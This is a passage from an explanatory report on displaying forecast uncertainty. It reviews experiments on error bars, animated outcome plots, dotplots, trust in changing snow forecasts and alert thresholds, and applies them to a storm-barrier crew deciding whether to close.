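| Error bar | The average, with a line covering a range, often 95% | Imagines how the runs spread out along the line and past its end |
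| Band | The same range as a shaded strip over time | Does the same at the hour of high tide |
| Density or violin plot | A shape that is tallest or widest where most runs lie | Compares the area beyond the crest with the whole area |
| Overlaid runs | One line for each run | Judges what share of the lines cross the crest |
| Cumulative curve | The share of runs above each level | Reads the height of the curve at the crest |
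| Quantile dotplot | 20 or 50 dots, each standing for an equal share of the runs | Counts the dots beyond the crest |
| Hypothetical outcome plot | One run at a time, as an animation | Watches, and counts or senses how often the water goes over |

Dotplots and animations show a probability as outcomes that viewers can count, because many studies have found that people reason better about "12 times in 100" than about a percentage. Viewers can also count overlaid runs if there are only a few. When there are many, the lines merge and viewers have to judge how dark the merged area is.

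### Comparing one quantity and two

Hullman, Resnick and Adar (2015) named the animated display in *Hypothetical Outcome Plots Outperform Error Bars and Violin Plots*. They told 288 people that scientists had measured a chemical in many vials of sea water. Each person worked through nine charts of one kind: error bars covering 95% of the vials, violin plots, or an animation that showed a new vial every 0.4 seconds. The table gives the average distance, in percentage points, between people's answers and the correct ones. In the first three rows, the limit was above the average for some people and below it for others, so there are two correct answers.

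| Question | Correct answer | Animation | Violin plot | Error bars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How often is A above the limit? | 5% or 95% | 14 | 35 | 21 |
| The same, with a wider spread | 39% or 61% | 13 | 10 | 11 |
| The same, with a more distant limit | 12% or 88% | 14 | 11 | 14 |
| How often is B larger than A? | 59% | 11 | 37 | 38 |
| The same, when A and B rise and fall together | 85% | 10 | 63 | 60 |
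| How often is B the largest of three? | 66% | 14 | 37 | 36 |

The third row almost exactly matches the barrier crew's case at 11:00, with the limit 1.18 standard deviations from the middle and a 12% chance of passing it. People were wrong by 11 to 14 percentage points whichever chart they used. Untrained viewers could not tell 12% from 17% on any of these charts without a number printed beside it.

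With two quantities, the animation was far better. Many people who saw error bars or violin plots answered below 50% even though B had the higher average, and Hullman and colleagues suspect that many did not know how to make a good guess. In the fifth row, static charts could not have given the answer, because two separate error bars look the same there as in the fourth row. The averages were still five units apart and the spread was the same, but A and B were strongly correlated, so B was larger in 85% of vials instead of 59%.

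Common random numbers give a barrier crew paired runs, with one run for eleven o'clock and one for noon in each pair. Showing a separate range for each time would hide the pairing, while an animation that drew both runs of a pair in the same frame would show it.

When the spread was wide, viewers estimated an average with an error of 9.6 units from animation, against 4.2 from violin plots and 2.1 from error bars. Animation also brings back sampling noise. The typical viewer watched 89 frames per chart, about 36 seconds. A share of 12% estimated from 89 random frames has a standard error of 3.4 percentage points, even if the animation draws on 5,000 runs.

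### Deciding whether a trend is there

Operators want to know whether a movement on the screen reflects a real change. *Hypothetical Outcome Plots Help Untrained Observers Judge Trends in Ambiguous Data*, by Kale, Nguyen and colleagues, reports the experiments closest to this question. Participants played a newspaper editor who sees a bar chart of the jobs added in each month of one year and must choose a headline, "growth" or "no growth". With no growth, the monthly figures varied randomly around 150,000, with a standard deviation of 95,000. With growth, the average rose from 150,000 in January to 350,000 in December, with the same random variation. The chart could therefore rise by chance even when there was no growth.

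Two reference displays beside the chart showed what each kind of year looks like, including noise. The experimenters varied only these reference displays. To estimate how much evidence each person needed to be right about three times in four, they made the charts harder when a participant kept answering correctly and easier after a mistake. They measured evidence on a logarithmic scale of how much better one trend explains the data than the other. The very easy charts mixed in as a check scored 9 on this scale.

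In the first experiment, 50 people judged 60 charts with error bars as the reference and 60 with animation. They needed 0.68 units less evidence with animation (95% confidence interval 0.14 to 1.19). The second experiment compared groups who saw either 50 overlaid lines or similar lines one at a time. At 0.4 seconds per line, the animation group needed 1.22 units less evidence (0.26 to 2.18). At 0.1 seconds per line, the advantage shrank to 0.74 units, which may have been chance. Most people did about equally well with either display. Much of the difference came from a few participants, mostly with overlaid lines, who could hardly do the task.

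An operator's task is harder than the editors' task. The editors knew that one of two exact patterns was behind the chart, saw all twelve months at once, and lost nothing if their headline was wrong. They only had to tell a trend from noise, whereas a crew must also consider faulty gauges, new data and real changes.

The reference display could still be used in a control room. The barrier's computer could repeat the 11:00 simulation twelve times with the same data and new random seeds, and show the crew the twelve results as if they were hourly updates. With 200 runs and a true share of 12%, the highest and lowest results would typically be more than seven points apart. After seeing a few such sequences, a crew would know how much the results can vary without a real change.

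### The needle that moved by itself

The New York Times, whose jobs charts Kale and colleagues adapted, also used animation in its live forecast of the 2016 presidential election. Speedometer-like gauges showed the expected result, and their needles quivered all evening. According to Quartz's *Those nerve-wracking New York Times dashboard fluctuations are not all real*, the forecast updated only once every 30 seconds. Between updates, the needles moved at random within the middle half of the simulated outcomes, a simulation artefact that the designers had added on purpose.

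Gregor, a member of the team, explains in the blog post *Why we used jittery gauges in our live election forecast* that the needles moved to show readers that the page was live and how precise the forecast was. The team feared that people would take a single middle value as the one likely result, and doubted that many could say how much better an 85% chance is than a 75% one. As votes came in, the forecast range narrowed and the needles moved less.

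One reader commented on the post that the jitter had implied a trend where none existed, so people saw their candidate's chances rise and fall when nothing had changed. The needle had kept moving when this reader was on a ferry without phone signal. Another reader objected that the number under the gauge jittered too, which made the data feel unreliable. Gregor agreed that the page should have explained the movement, which the team had forgotten to do, but would still have used the jitter.

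Some of the needles' movement that evening was real. Quartz's *It's okay to look at the New York Times election needle* describes how Donald Trump's chances rose slowly as early counties reported better results for him than the polls had suggested. The needle showed this rise and its random wandering in the same way. The wandering was smooth because the designers used a kind of random noise that computer artists use to draw clouds. Each position lay close to the one before, so the needle drifted as it would after real news. A hypothetical outcome plot jumps about instead, because each frame is a separate draw. The wandering also understated the uncertainty, since half of the simulated outcomes lay outside its range.

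These complaints are comments, not measurements, and Gregor attributed most of the stress to the election result. The Times nevertheless switched the jitter off for all its 2017 forecasts. In 2018 it let readers turn the jitter on or off, with a reminder, quoted by FlowingData, that switching it off "only hides the uncertainty". According to Salon (2018), the jitter was gone by the midterm elections that November. In 2020 the paper published needles only for the three states with detailed enough data. Reuters Institute's *Moving the needle* (2024) describes plans for reporters to explain, beside the forecast for the next presidential election, which votes to expect and in what order.

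A barrier display that animates its runs risks the same confusion. It would need to mark when an update arrives and make that step look different from the frame changes between updates.

### The range of the average and the range of outcomes

An error bar may show how much individual outcomes vary or how precise the estimate of their average is. Nelson calls the first risk and the second error. Charts often leave readers to guess which one a bar shows. Hofman, Goldstein and Hullman, in *How Visualizing Inferential Uncertainty Can Mislead Readers About Treatment Effects*, cite a review of one scientific journal's 2012 articles in which 49% of error bars showed the standard error, 42% showed the standard deviation, and 5% had no explanation.

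One experiment tested how the type of interval shown affects judgement. Participants imagined sliding a boulder across ice against an equally skilled opponent, with 250 "Ice Dollars" for the winner. They could rent a special boulder that slides 104 metres on average, against 100 for the standard one. Both have a standard deviation of 15.3 metres, so the special boulder raises the chance of winning from 50% to 57%, which makes it worth 17.5 Ice Dollars. Some participants saw a chart of 95% confidence intervals, which gave the averages to within about a metre. Others saw 95% prediction intervals, which extended about 30 metres either side of the averages.

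The analysis covered 1,743 people. Participants shown confidence intervals estimated on average that the special boulder would win 86% of the time, and offered 80 Ice Dollars for it. Those shown prediction intervals estimated 67% and offered 50. A caption explaining both kinds of interval narrowed the gap in offers to 72 against 54.

A second experiment, with 1,830 people in the analysis, added two charts. One drew the confidence intervals on the longer axis used for prediction intervals, which reduced the average offer from 88 Ice Dollars to 70. The other was an animation, which reduced it to 49, compared with 52 for prediction intervals. When the true chance of winning was 76% instead of 57%, estimates rose by about 10 points with prediction intervals or animation and came close to the right figure. With confidence intervals, the average estimate rose by only 3 points, because most people's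 estimates were already so high.

At the barrier, 200 simulated peaks with a standard deviation of 20 centimetres give an average accurate to about 3 centimetres either way, while tonight's actual tide may fall 39 centimetres either side of it. The crew needs the wide range to decide whether to close, and the narrow one to judge whether a rise of 2 centimetres in the average is noise. Hofman and colleagues asked only about single outcomes, so the advantage they found for the wide range applies to the decision on whether to close.

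### Judging by distance

In *Visual Reasoning Strategies for Effect Size Judgments and Decisions*, Kale, Kay and Hullman (2020) tested whether a line marking the average distracts people from the spread. Their 622 participants managed an imaginary sports team. Each chart compared the points the team might score with and without a new player. Participants estimated how often the team would do better with the player, then decided whether to pay $1 million for a better chance at an award of $3.17 million. Each participant used one of four displays, with the averages marked in half of the trials.

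Marking the averages made little difference to the estimates. It added 0.8 percentage points of error when the distributions were narrow and changed the error by at most 1.5 points when they were wide. The type of display mattered more. Without marked averages, estimates were wrong by 8.6 points on average with 20-dot quantile dotplots, 12.4 with densities, 14.0 with animation and 14.8 with intervals.

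Animation's large advantage in the sea-water experiment had therefore almost disappeared. Two differences may explain this, since either could have raised the scores of people with intervals. Participants now had 32 main trials and were told after each whether the team had won, and the analysis excluded anyone who failed an attention check.

The displays ranked differently for decisions than for estimates, and none was best at both. Many people who estimated poorly decided well. When the distributions were wide, people bought the player too readily with every display, as if they needed 9.5 percentage points less improvement in the chance of winning than the prices justified. Marking the averages increased this bias by about two percentage points.

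The written answers suggest why. Of the 442 people who described their method clearly enough to classify, 275 (62%) relied on the distance between the two distributions and did not mention the spread. On a fixed axis, wide distributions have to lie further apart than narrow ones to represent the same advantage, so distance alone overstates the advantage when the distributions are wide and understates it when they are narrow.

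This habit could mislead a barrier crew most when time is short. On a fixed centimetre scale, a rise of 4.4 centimetres looks equally small at eleven o'clock and at three, but it can change the chance of overtopping much more at three because the spread has usually shrunk by then.

### Catching a bus with fifty dots

Some displays have helped people make better decisions when money was at stake. In *Uncertainty Displays Using Quantile Dotplots or CDFs Improve Transit Decision-Making*, Fernandes, Walls and colleagues (2018) had 408 people each decide 40 times when to leave for a bus stop. Participants earned coins for time at home or a festival and lost them for time waiting in the street, and the coins were exchanged for real money. After each decision they learned when the bus had come. Each person used one of ten displays, including one that showed only a single predicted arrival time.

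The experimenters scored each choice by the average amount it would earn, as a share of the highest average possible, so the luck of a particular bus did not affect the score. By the last trial, people shown 50-dot plots reached 97% of the best possible payoff, about five percentage points more than people shown a single time. They were also more consistent, with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points against about 7. Cumulative curves did nearly as well, although designers often think them too difficult for the public. *When(ish) is My Bus?* (Kay, Kola and colleagues, 2016) had earlier found that dotplots make people's probability estimates about 1.15 times less variable than density plots do.

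Plain text worked only sometimes. One version gave the bus an 85% chance of arriving at or after a stated time, and people using it hardly improved over 40 trials. Versions with 60% and 99% worked almost as well as the better charts. A sentence with one percentage suits a viewer whose best cut-off happens to be that percentage, whereas a dotplot lets each viewer choose a cut-off. For the barrier crew, the right cut-off might be 15% or 1.5%, depending on what a flood would cost.

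A dotplot also rounds the share of runs over the crest, to the nearest 5 percentage points with 20 dots and the nearest 2 with 50, so the rise from 12% to 17% moves only two or three of the 50 dots over the crest. Neither plot can show a risk of 1.5% accurately, and decisions about a barrier that protects a city may depend on risks that small.

The bus riders also had 40 results to learn from in about ten minutes, while a barrier crew may see only a few storms in a winter.

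### Several forecasts of the same thing

Different groups often simulate the same future. During the COVID-19 pandemic, several teams estimated the same risks with different methods, data and assumptions, and the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention passed their forecasts on to officials and the public. A display of such forecasts has to show how uncertain each one is and how closely the forecasts agree. Padilla, Powell and colleagues (2021) note that one forecast often contains several types of uncertainty.

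Pooling forecasts into a single band can hide disagreement between them. Suppose three centres forecast tides of 280, 300 and 320 centimetres, each with a spread of 10 centimetres. Their pooled runs have an average of 300 and a spread of 19 centimetres, the same as if all three centres had forecast 300 with a spread of 19. In the first case, at least two of the centres are probably wrong about something, and the next observations may show which. In the second, the centres agree that the tide can't yet be forecast more precisely. Separate bands or dotplots for each centre would show a crew which case it faced, which would help it decide whether to wait for another update.

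### Hospital planners and lower confidence

Even trained researchers often misunderstand error bars and confidence intervals. Hofman and colleagues cite a study in which most of the psychologists, neuroscientists and medical researchers tested did not understand how overlapping error bars relate to statistical significance. In another study, researchers and graduate students accepted, on average, more than half of a list of false statements about confidence intervals.

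Rollwagen, Schiller and colleagues (2026), in *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling*, tested a display on 16 hospital staff who might use it at work. Twelve of them were ward managers or assistant managers who plan shifts. The software forecast how much care patients would need and how many staff would be absent for each shift over the next 30 days.

Each participant used three versions of the display. The first drew each forecast as a line. The second added a shaded band for the range of likely values, with a button that opened a short explanation. The third also had a chart comparing the previous month's forecasts with what had happened. Participants answered questions about particular days and then rated their confidence in their decisions from 1 to 7. The question scores run from 0 to 1 and penalise both wrong days and missed days.

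| | Line only | Line and band | Line, band and past record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding the days that need action | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Finding the days with the least uncertain care forecast | – | 0.38 | 0.28 |
| Finding the days with the most uncertain absence forecast | – | 0.31 | 0.50 |
| Confidence in decisions | 5.00 | 3.94 | 4.44 |

The uncertainty band lowered participants' confidence by about one point on the scale, a statistically significant difference. It did not change how well they identified the days when they had to act, which the software also highlighted. Most participants could not interpret the band, even with an explanation that a wider band means a less certain forecast.

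The lower confidence could be a proper response to an uncertain forecast or discomfort with a chart people did not understand, and the study cannot separate the two. The researchers drew the bands by hand to suit the questions, and no decision had an outcome that could show whether confidence of 5 or 4 was better justified. Hullman and colleagues left confidence out of their experiment for a similar reason, since nobody can say how much is correct. Kale and colleagues tried to calculate an ideal level for each participant in the jobs experiments, but their model predicted the actual ratings poorly. Animation produced slightly higher confidence than error bars in their first experiment and slightly lower confidence than overlaid lines in the second.

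The past record resembles the short history of recent tides that a barrier display could offer. Confidence was higher with the record than with the band alone, but with 16 people the difference may be chance. Practice could also explain the improvement, because the version with the record always came last. Ratings of trust in the software did not differ significantly between the versions.

In a second task, the software suggested six changes to a shift plan, with or without a brief reason for each. Participants accepted about the same number either way, 4.50 with reasons and 4.44 without, and were equally confident. However, eye-tracking glasses showed that they spent 64% of the time looking at the plan itself when reasons were on the screen, compared with 71% when they were not. If a control room display explained each jump in a forecast, operators might also look less at the gauges, which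 they would need if the explanation was wrong.

Rollwagen and colleagues also cite an experiment on skin cancer screening with more encouraging results. People who saw an AI system's uncertainty as a frequency, such as a number of cases in a hundred, were better at adjusting how much they relied on the system. A count of past tides or simulated floods may therefore suit a crew better than an uncertainty band.

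### Two forecasts on one screen

None of these experiments showed participants the previous and new forecasts for the same moment side by side and had them judge whether the difference reflected a real change. Other experiments address the separate question of how people's trust changes when successive forecasts differ. The barrier crew at noon would still need a display that shows the change from 12% to 17% next to the change that noise alone would produce.

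One design would place a 50-dot plot for 11:00 above one for 12:00, with a line marking the crest through both. A line of text could state that the share has risen by five points, and that new random numbers alone would change it by no more than about seven points in either direction in 19 out of 20 updates. If the staff use common random numbers, an animation could instead show each run's old and new peaks together.

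A third design would adapt the *line-up*, which Hullman and colleagues describe. The computer hides the real chart among others generated by chance alone. For the barrier, it could chart 19 changes between batches run with the same data but different seeds, and place the observed change from eleven to noon among them. If only the random numbers have changed, an operator has one chance in twenty of picking out the real chart. An operator who finds it at once has good reason to look for a cause. A line-up takes time, though, and may suit the staff who maintain the simulation better than a crew with a deadline.

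The experiments on single forecasts suggest how a crew could misread such displays. It might mistake the range expected from noise for the range of possible tides, as the boulder players confused averages with single slides. It might also judge by the distance between the two plots and ignore their width.

A useful experiment would mix updates that differ only in their random numbers with updates that reflect new data, a faulty gauge or a failed pump. It would score what operators do as well as what they think caused the change, since the sports managers who made poor estimates often made good decisions. It would also need to count the real rises that operators dismiss. With 200 runs per update, most true rises of five points would fall inside the range marked as noise, and operators who had learned to trust the marking would ignore them.

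## Experiments on trust in forecasts that change

Many weather forecasters believe that changing a forecast costs them the public's trust, so some hold back revisions. The National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration, which runs the US National Weather Service, also recommends keeping forecasts consistent. Burgeno and Joslyn (2020) describe a possible consequence in *The Impact of Weather Forecast Inconsistency on User Trust*. On a Wednesday in October 2016, forecasters in western Washington State warned of destructive winds that Saturday. By late Friday the chance of an extreme storm was clearly falling, but they did not immediately downgrade the public forecast. The storm shrank and moved further offshore, Saturday was only windy, and critics across the country called the forecast a gross exaggeration.

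The forecasters had avoided a visible change to their forecast but made a visible error. Burgeno and Joslyn set out to measure how much each reduces trust, which determines whether that was a good choice.

### Two snow forecasts and one decision

Their participants, psychology students at the University of Washington, advised schools on whether to close for snow. Each round had four screens. The first two showed forecasts of Wednesday's snowfall in inches, one made on Monday and the other on Tuesday. After each forecast, students wrote how much snow they expected and the smallest and largest amounts that would not surprise them, and rated their trust on a six-point scale. On the third screen, they chose whether to close the school. The fourth showed how much snow had fallen and how many points they had lost, and they rated their trust again.

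Students began with 120 points and played 24 rounds. They lost 2 points each time they closed the school, and 6 points each time they kept it open and six inches or more of snow fell. At the end, they earned a dollar for every four points they had above 72. A student who closed the school every time would finish with 72 points and earn nothing.

The two forecasts were the same in half of the main rounds and differed by one or two inches in the other half. Independently of this, half of the Tuesday forecasts were exactly right, and the other half were two inches off and on the wrong side of the six-inch limit. This let Burgeno and Joslyn compare the effect of a change with that of an error. *The Effect of Forecast Inconsistency and Explicit Uncertainty Estimates on Trust* (Burgeno, 2022) gives the full results of three such experiments, with 363, 162 and 158 students. The table shows the average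 trust ratings after students had seen the snowfall.

| Monday and Tuesday forecasts | Tuesday forecast | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 | Experiment 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same | Right | 3.45 | 3.54 | 3.70 |
| Different | Right | 3.25 | 3.29 | 3.21 |
| Same | Wrong | 2.96 | 3.10 | 3.11 |
| Different | Wrong | 2.90 | 2.96 | 2.89 |

Both changes and errors lowered trust, but errors lowered it more. The effect sizes (Cohen's d) in the three experiments were 0.79, 0.69 and 0.79 for errors, and 0.24, 0.34 and 0.61 for changes.

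The two middle rows are closest to the choice in the windstorm, which was either to update and be right or to hold steady and be wrong. Updating earned more trust in the first two experiments, but in the third the difference was small enough to be due to chance. A real forecaster has a harder choice, because the newer forecast is more accurate only on average.

Trust fell less when students rated it after the second forecast and before the outcome, which is the moment that matters most to an operator. Changing the forecast had effects of 0.17, 0.24 and 0.39 on those ratings. The loss also did not build up over repeated rounds. Students played six rounds in a row with the same fictional weather company, which gave two forecasts per round and either always changed its forecast or never did. Their trust showed a significant trend in only one of 24 such blocks.

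### What students did after a change

Students still used the latest forecast when they trusted it less. Each additional inch in Tuesday's forecast raised their own estimate by about 0.8 inches, compared with 0.04 to 0.13 inches for Monday's. They also treated a change as a sign of uncertainty. In the first experiment, the gap between the smallest and largest amounts that would not surprise them averaged 3.53 inches after a change and 3.35 inches without one.

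In the second experiment, when Tuesday's forecast was 4 inches, students closed the school 9% of the time if Monday's had been the same and 23% of the time if it had been different. Burgeno and Joslyn conclude that these changes made people more cautious.

But when Tuesday's forecast was 7 inches, a change from Monday's forecast reduced closures slightly, from 95% to 91%, which caution would not explain. Students may have given Monday's forecast some weight. Half of the changed 4-inch forecasts had come down from 6 inches, which would have made some students close. The other half had gone up from 2 inches, which could hardly lower a closure rate of 9%. With a 7-inch forecast, the same effect would reduce closures, because a rate of 95% has little room to rise.

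The extra closures were good decisions in this game. In the 16 main rounds, six inches or more fell half the time, whatever the forecast. Following Tuesday's forecast every time would have lost 40 points, while always closing would have lost 32. The forecasts therefore did not help in choosing between closing and staying open, which may be one reason average trust stayed near the middle of the scale.

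### Forecasts from a real storm

For a more realistic test, Burgeno and Joslyn (2023), in *The Impact of Forecast Inconsistency and Probabilistic Forecasts on Users’ Trust*, used the records of a snowstorm that crossed the eastern United States on 9 February 2017. They treated 130 pairs of forecasts from different places as separate events and showed them to 398 students. The predicted snowfall changed by up to 8 inches between Monday and Tuesday. Half of the students saw only the predicted snowfall in inches, and the others also saw the probability of six inches or more.

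Each inch of error in the Tuesday forecast raised the odds of a lower trust rating by about 15%. Each inch of change between the two forecasts cut those odds by about 8%, so a change slightly raised trust. Adding the probability cut the odds of a lower rating by about 20%, with a margin of error from 1% to 35%.

Suppose half of the students would give a low rating to a steady forecast that turned out exactly right. In this model, a four-inch error would raise that share to 64%, and a four-inch change in the forecast would lower it to 43%. Showing the probability would lower it by about as much as the four-inch change.

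Students could also use the probability to decide whether to close the school, if they could work out the break-even point. If the probability of six inches or more is p, staying open loses 6p points on average and closing always loses 2, so the two are equal when p is one third. At 50%, staying open loses 3 points on average, so closing is better. At 20%, staying open loses 1.2 on average, so it is the better choice. The barrier crew's 15% limit comes from the same calculation with different losses.

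Students who saw only the inches had to guess whether the probability was above or below 33%. Their odds of closing were 23 times higher when closing was the better choice than when it was not, compared with 44 times higher for students who saw the probability. If both groups closed on 20% of the days when they should have stayed open, the inches group would have closed on 85% of the days when they should have closed, and the probability group on 92%. Seeing the probability gained students only about 0.06 points per round, or about 8 points (25 cents) over 130 rounds.

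Failures to close made up 65% of the mistakes, so larger changes improved decisions by leading students to close more often. Part of this improvement was luck, because the places with the largest changes also tended to have the highest chance of heavy snow.

A probability seems to help only if it is calibrated. In the first of the 2020 experiments, half of the students saw probabilities between 30% and 60%, but six inches or more of snow fell half the time whatever the probability. Those probabilities had no detectable effect on trust. For the 2023 experiment, Burgeno and Joslyn adjusted the storm's probabilities to match the outcomes, so that six inches or more fell on three of the ten occasions with a 30% chance. The weather service's original probabilities had been too low at the high end, where heavy snow followed every forecast of about 70% or more, so the students saw better probabilities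 than the service had supplied.

Earlier studies of forecast errors had similar results. In a 2012 experiment by Joslyn and LeClerc, which Burgeno describes, participants used forecasts of the overnight low temperature to decide whether to salt roads. Large errors reduced trust, even long after the forecasts had improved. People who also saw the probability of freezing trusted the forecasts more and made better decisions. Joslyn and her colleagues think a forecast seems "less wrong" after a miss if it included the uncertainty. In a later study, adding probabilities preserved more trust than reducing false alarms did.

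### Steadiness as a sign of skill

Other experiments support the forecasters' fear. Losee and Joslyn (2018) showed people successive forecasts of thunderstorms and snow, and found that they trusted steady forecasts more than changing ones. Some of the changes were verbal, such as from a "dusting of snow" to "several inches".

Economists have studied why people might prefer steadiness. In *Preferences for Consistency*, Falk and Zimmermann (2011) asked participants to estimate how often the letter "e" appeared in a text of 1,966 letters, which they saw for one minute. The participants then did the same with a second text, knowing that the number was the same. Both texts contained 233. Each of 32 judges then chose one of two estimators for a third task, and earned more if that person did well. The judges saw only how far apart each person's two estimates were.

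Three quarters of the judges chose the steadier estimator. Estimators whose two answers were within five letters of each other had about a 70% chance of being chosen, compared with about 22% for those whose answers differed by more than 31 letters.

The judges' rule made sense, but it stopped working once the estimators knew about it. In a separate group that no judge would assess, people whose two answers were closer together were also more accurate. The gap between their answers averaged 54 letters and had a correlation of 0.43 with the size of their errors. Among people competing for selection, the gap averaged only 17 letters and had no detectable relation to accuracy. Falk and Zimmermann's 2017 article, *Consistency as a Signal of Skills*, reaches the same main conclusion, that people associate consistency with skill and act consistently because others value it.

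Simulation staff who reuse the same random seeds all day also make their results look misleadingly steady, and a manager who judged simulations by how little the results changed would reward that steadiness.

The wish to look consistent can also affect the forecaster's own judgement. In another of Falk and Zimmermann's experiments, people estimated the number of peas in a bowl that held 3,000. One group gave the experimenter a first estimate and then learned that an earlier group's average guess was 2,615. A second group learned this before giving any estimate. The first group gave final answers further from 2,615 and earned less. A forecaster who has already published a number may be similarly slow to revise it, even without a deliberate policy of smoothing.

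### Why the results differ

A change may reduce trust more when it reverses the decision. In the third of the 2020 experiments, where changes had the largest effect, every change crossed the six-inch limit, compared with only half in the first two. In the 2023 experiment 31% did, and changes raised trust. The barrier crew's rise from 12% to 17% crosses the 15% limit for closing, so it would probably be among the changes that reduce trust most.

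However, the second and third experiments also differed in how often a change improved the forecast. In the second, every change brought the forecast closer to the snowfall that followed, while in the third, half of the changes moved it from the right figure to a wrong one. Students may have lost trust because the changes reversed their decisions or because the changes so often made the forecast worse, and the results cannot separate these two explanations.

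Trust may also depend on whether the outcome confirms the change. In the 2017 storm, outcomes confirmed the changes unusually often. Most of the changes were increases, and in 72% of those cases even more snow fell than Tuesday's forecast had predicted. Burgeno and Joslyn suggest that people expect a trend to continue and trust the forecast more when it does. In ECMWF's archives, though, trends are no more common than reversals. In the first of the 2020 experiments, trust averaged 2.93 when the snowfall continued the trend and 2.86 when it reversed it, a difference that could be chance. This is some evidence against their explanation, but the changes in those rounds were only one inch.

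The most important difference for simulations may be what caused the change. A weather forecaster receives a day's new measurements between Monday and Tuesday, and the students behaved as if they knew this. Falk and Zimmermann's estimators learned nothing between the two texts, so the gap between their answers showed only how erratic their method was. People can reasonably respect a change caused by new information and distrust one that isn't. A simulation produces both kinds, and the display in the barrier control room does not distinguish them.

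People may also tolerate changing estimates better than changing advice. Burgeno and Joslyn cite a study of African Americans who did not leave New Orleans before Hurricane Katrina. It found that conflicting evacuation orders made the danger seem less serious and contributed to their decision to stay. The snow forecasts gave amounts, and the students decided what to do. A control room that told its crew to close the barrier, then to leave it open, then to close it might lose more trust than one that reported 12%, then 17%, then 14%.

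### Weak signals and strong ones

Trust ratings do not show whether people change their minds by the right amount. Augenblick and colleagues tested this directly with 500 people and 16 strengths of evidence. Participants judged which of two equally likely possibilities was true after seeing one signal that pointed to the right answer with probability p. Someone who reasons correctly should assign probability p to the answer the signal indicates.

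People were too sure when p was below 60% and not sure enough when it was above two thirds, with the switch at about 64%. They treated the weakest signals as if they were twice as strong as they were. Most earlier experiments had used only signals of 60% or more, which explains why researchers had usually found that people react too little to evidence.

Augenblick and colleagues fit a curve to these results. If a signal has probability p of being right, its strength S is the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p), and people act as if the strength were 0.88 × S^0.76. A signal that is right 51% of the time leaves them about 52% sure, and one that is right 90% of the time leaves them only 83% sure.

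The same pattern appeared where people had much more money at stake. In more than five million transactions on a sports betting market, prices moved too much early in a game and too little near the end, although hockey was a partial exception. Prices of options on the American stock market also moved too much until about two weeks before the contracts expired. News tends to be weak evidence when the outcome is distant and to become stronger as it approaches. A barrier crew that responded the same way would overreact to small hourly changes in the morning and underreact to a large, well-founded jump in the afternoon, when it has least time to correct the mistake.

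### What the snow experiments leave untested

A student who plays 130 rounds learns each outcome within seconds of the decision, whereas a barrier crew may face only a few storms in a winter and may never learn whether a closure was needed. The students were also about 19 years old on average and had no responsibility for real schools. Burgeno and Joslyn cite evidence that the wider public uses probabilities about as well as students do, but none of their experiments tested professional operators. The experiments also measured only confidence in the quality of the forecast, not trust in the forecaster's intentions.

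Each snowfall in the snow experiments had only two forecasts, so a forecast could change once but could not change back. The forecaster who told Nordhaus that jumpy forecasts would drive customers crazy was worried about repeated reversals, and the experiments cannot show whether that worry was justified.

Few experiments have tested whether people respond differently to different causes of error. *Weather forecasting automation error type, reliability, and transparency affect use* reports two experiments on school closures that used an automated snow forecast. The forecast's errors came from hard-to-predict weather in one experiment (208 participants) and from the program's miscalculations in the other (163 participants). Participants trusted and used the forecast more when it was right 90% of the time than when it was right 70% of the time, but they still relied too little on the 90% forecast.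 Each experiment had only one cause of error, and neither tested forecasts that changed.

None of the experiments showed people a forecast that had changed only because a computer had drawn new random numbers. Relying on the newest forecast, as the students did, is sensible for weather but would be a mistake in that case. In the 2023 experiment, students gave the second forecast about ten times as much weight as the first. A barrier crew that did the same with shares of 12% and 17% would settle on about 16.6% and close the barrier. If only the random numbers had changed, the pooled figure of 14.5% would be the better estimate, and a crew using it would leave the barrier open.

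## Alerts, false alarms and missed changes

A crew with other work to do can't study every update, so software can monitor the forecast and raise an alert when it changes. Like the crew, the software can't always distinguish sampling noise from a real change. Raising the alert threshold reduces interruptions over noise but makes the software miss more real changes.

### Sensitivity and threshold

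Engineers and psychologists developed *signal detection theory* in the 1950s to describe this trade-off. After a real change, an alert is a *hit* and silence is a *miss*. If nothing has changed, an alert is a false alarm and silence is a *correct rejection*.

Suppose the software scores each update by dividing the rise in the forecast by the rise that noise typically produces. When nothing has changed, the scores scatter around zero with a standard deviation of 1. After a real change of a given size, they scatter in the same way around a higher value. The alert's *sensitivity*, usually written d′, is the distance between the two centres. The *threshold* is the score at which the software raises an alert.

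Unless d′ is large, the two groups of scores overlap and no threshold separates them cleanly. Staff can change the threshold, but that only reduces false alarms by increasing misses, or the reverse. To raise d′, they need more runs or better data. If sampling noise is the only noise, four times as many runs double d′.

### Why most alerts about rare changes are false

In a hypothetical case, a crew receives 1,000 hourly updates over about six weeks, and ten of them follow a real change. The alert detects 90% of the real changes and also goes off on 5% of the other updates. This produces nine true alerts and about 50 false ones, so only about 15% of the alerts are true.

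The share of alerts that are true is rh/(rh + (1 − r)f), where r is the base rate (the share of updates that follow a real change), h is the hit rate and f is the false alarm rate. At a base rate of 1%, there are 99 quiet updates for every real change, so even a small false alarm rate produces many false alerts. In a stormy spell, one update in ten might follow a real change. An alert with a 90% hit rate and a 5% false alarm rate would then give 90 true alerts and 45 false ones per 1,000 updates, so 67% of its alerts would be true.

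A stricter threshold raises that share but misses more changes. The alert in this example has a d′ of 2.9. The table shows how it would perform at other thresholds, again with ten real changes in 1,000 updates.

| Threshold (score) | False alarm rate | True alerts | False alerts | Share of alerts that are true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.28 | 10% | 9.5 | 99 | 9% |
| 1.64 | 5% | 9.0 | 50 | 15% |
| 2.33 | 1% | 7.3 | 10 | 42% |
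| 3.09 | 0.1% | 4.4 | 1 | 81% |

Doubling the number of runs would raise d′ to 4.1. With the strictest threshold in the table, the alert would then catch 8.5 of the ten changes and still give only one false alert.

Whether 50 false alerts are too many depends on how long they take to check. At five minutes each, all 59 alerts would take about five hours over the six weeks, which one crew can manage. With ten such displays, the checks would take 49 hours.

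*Predicting Trust Dynamics Type Using Seven Personal Characteristics* (Chung and Yang, 2024) describes an experiment that shows how the base rate alone changes the mix of true and false alerts. Software searched drone photographs for people who might be a threat. In every version, it caught 80% of the threats and raised a false alarm in 40% of the trials without one. With 50 threats in 100 trials, it gave 40 true alerts and 20 false ones, and with ten threats it gave 8 true and 36 false.

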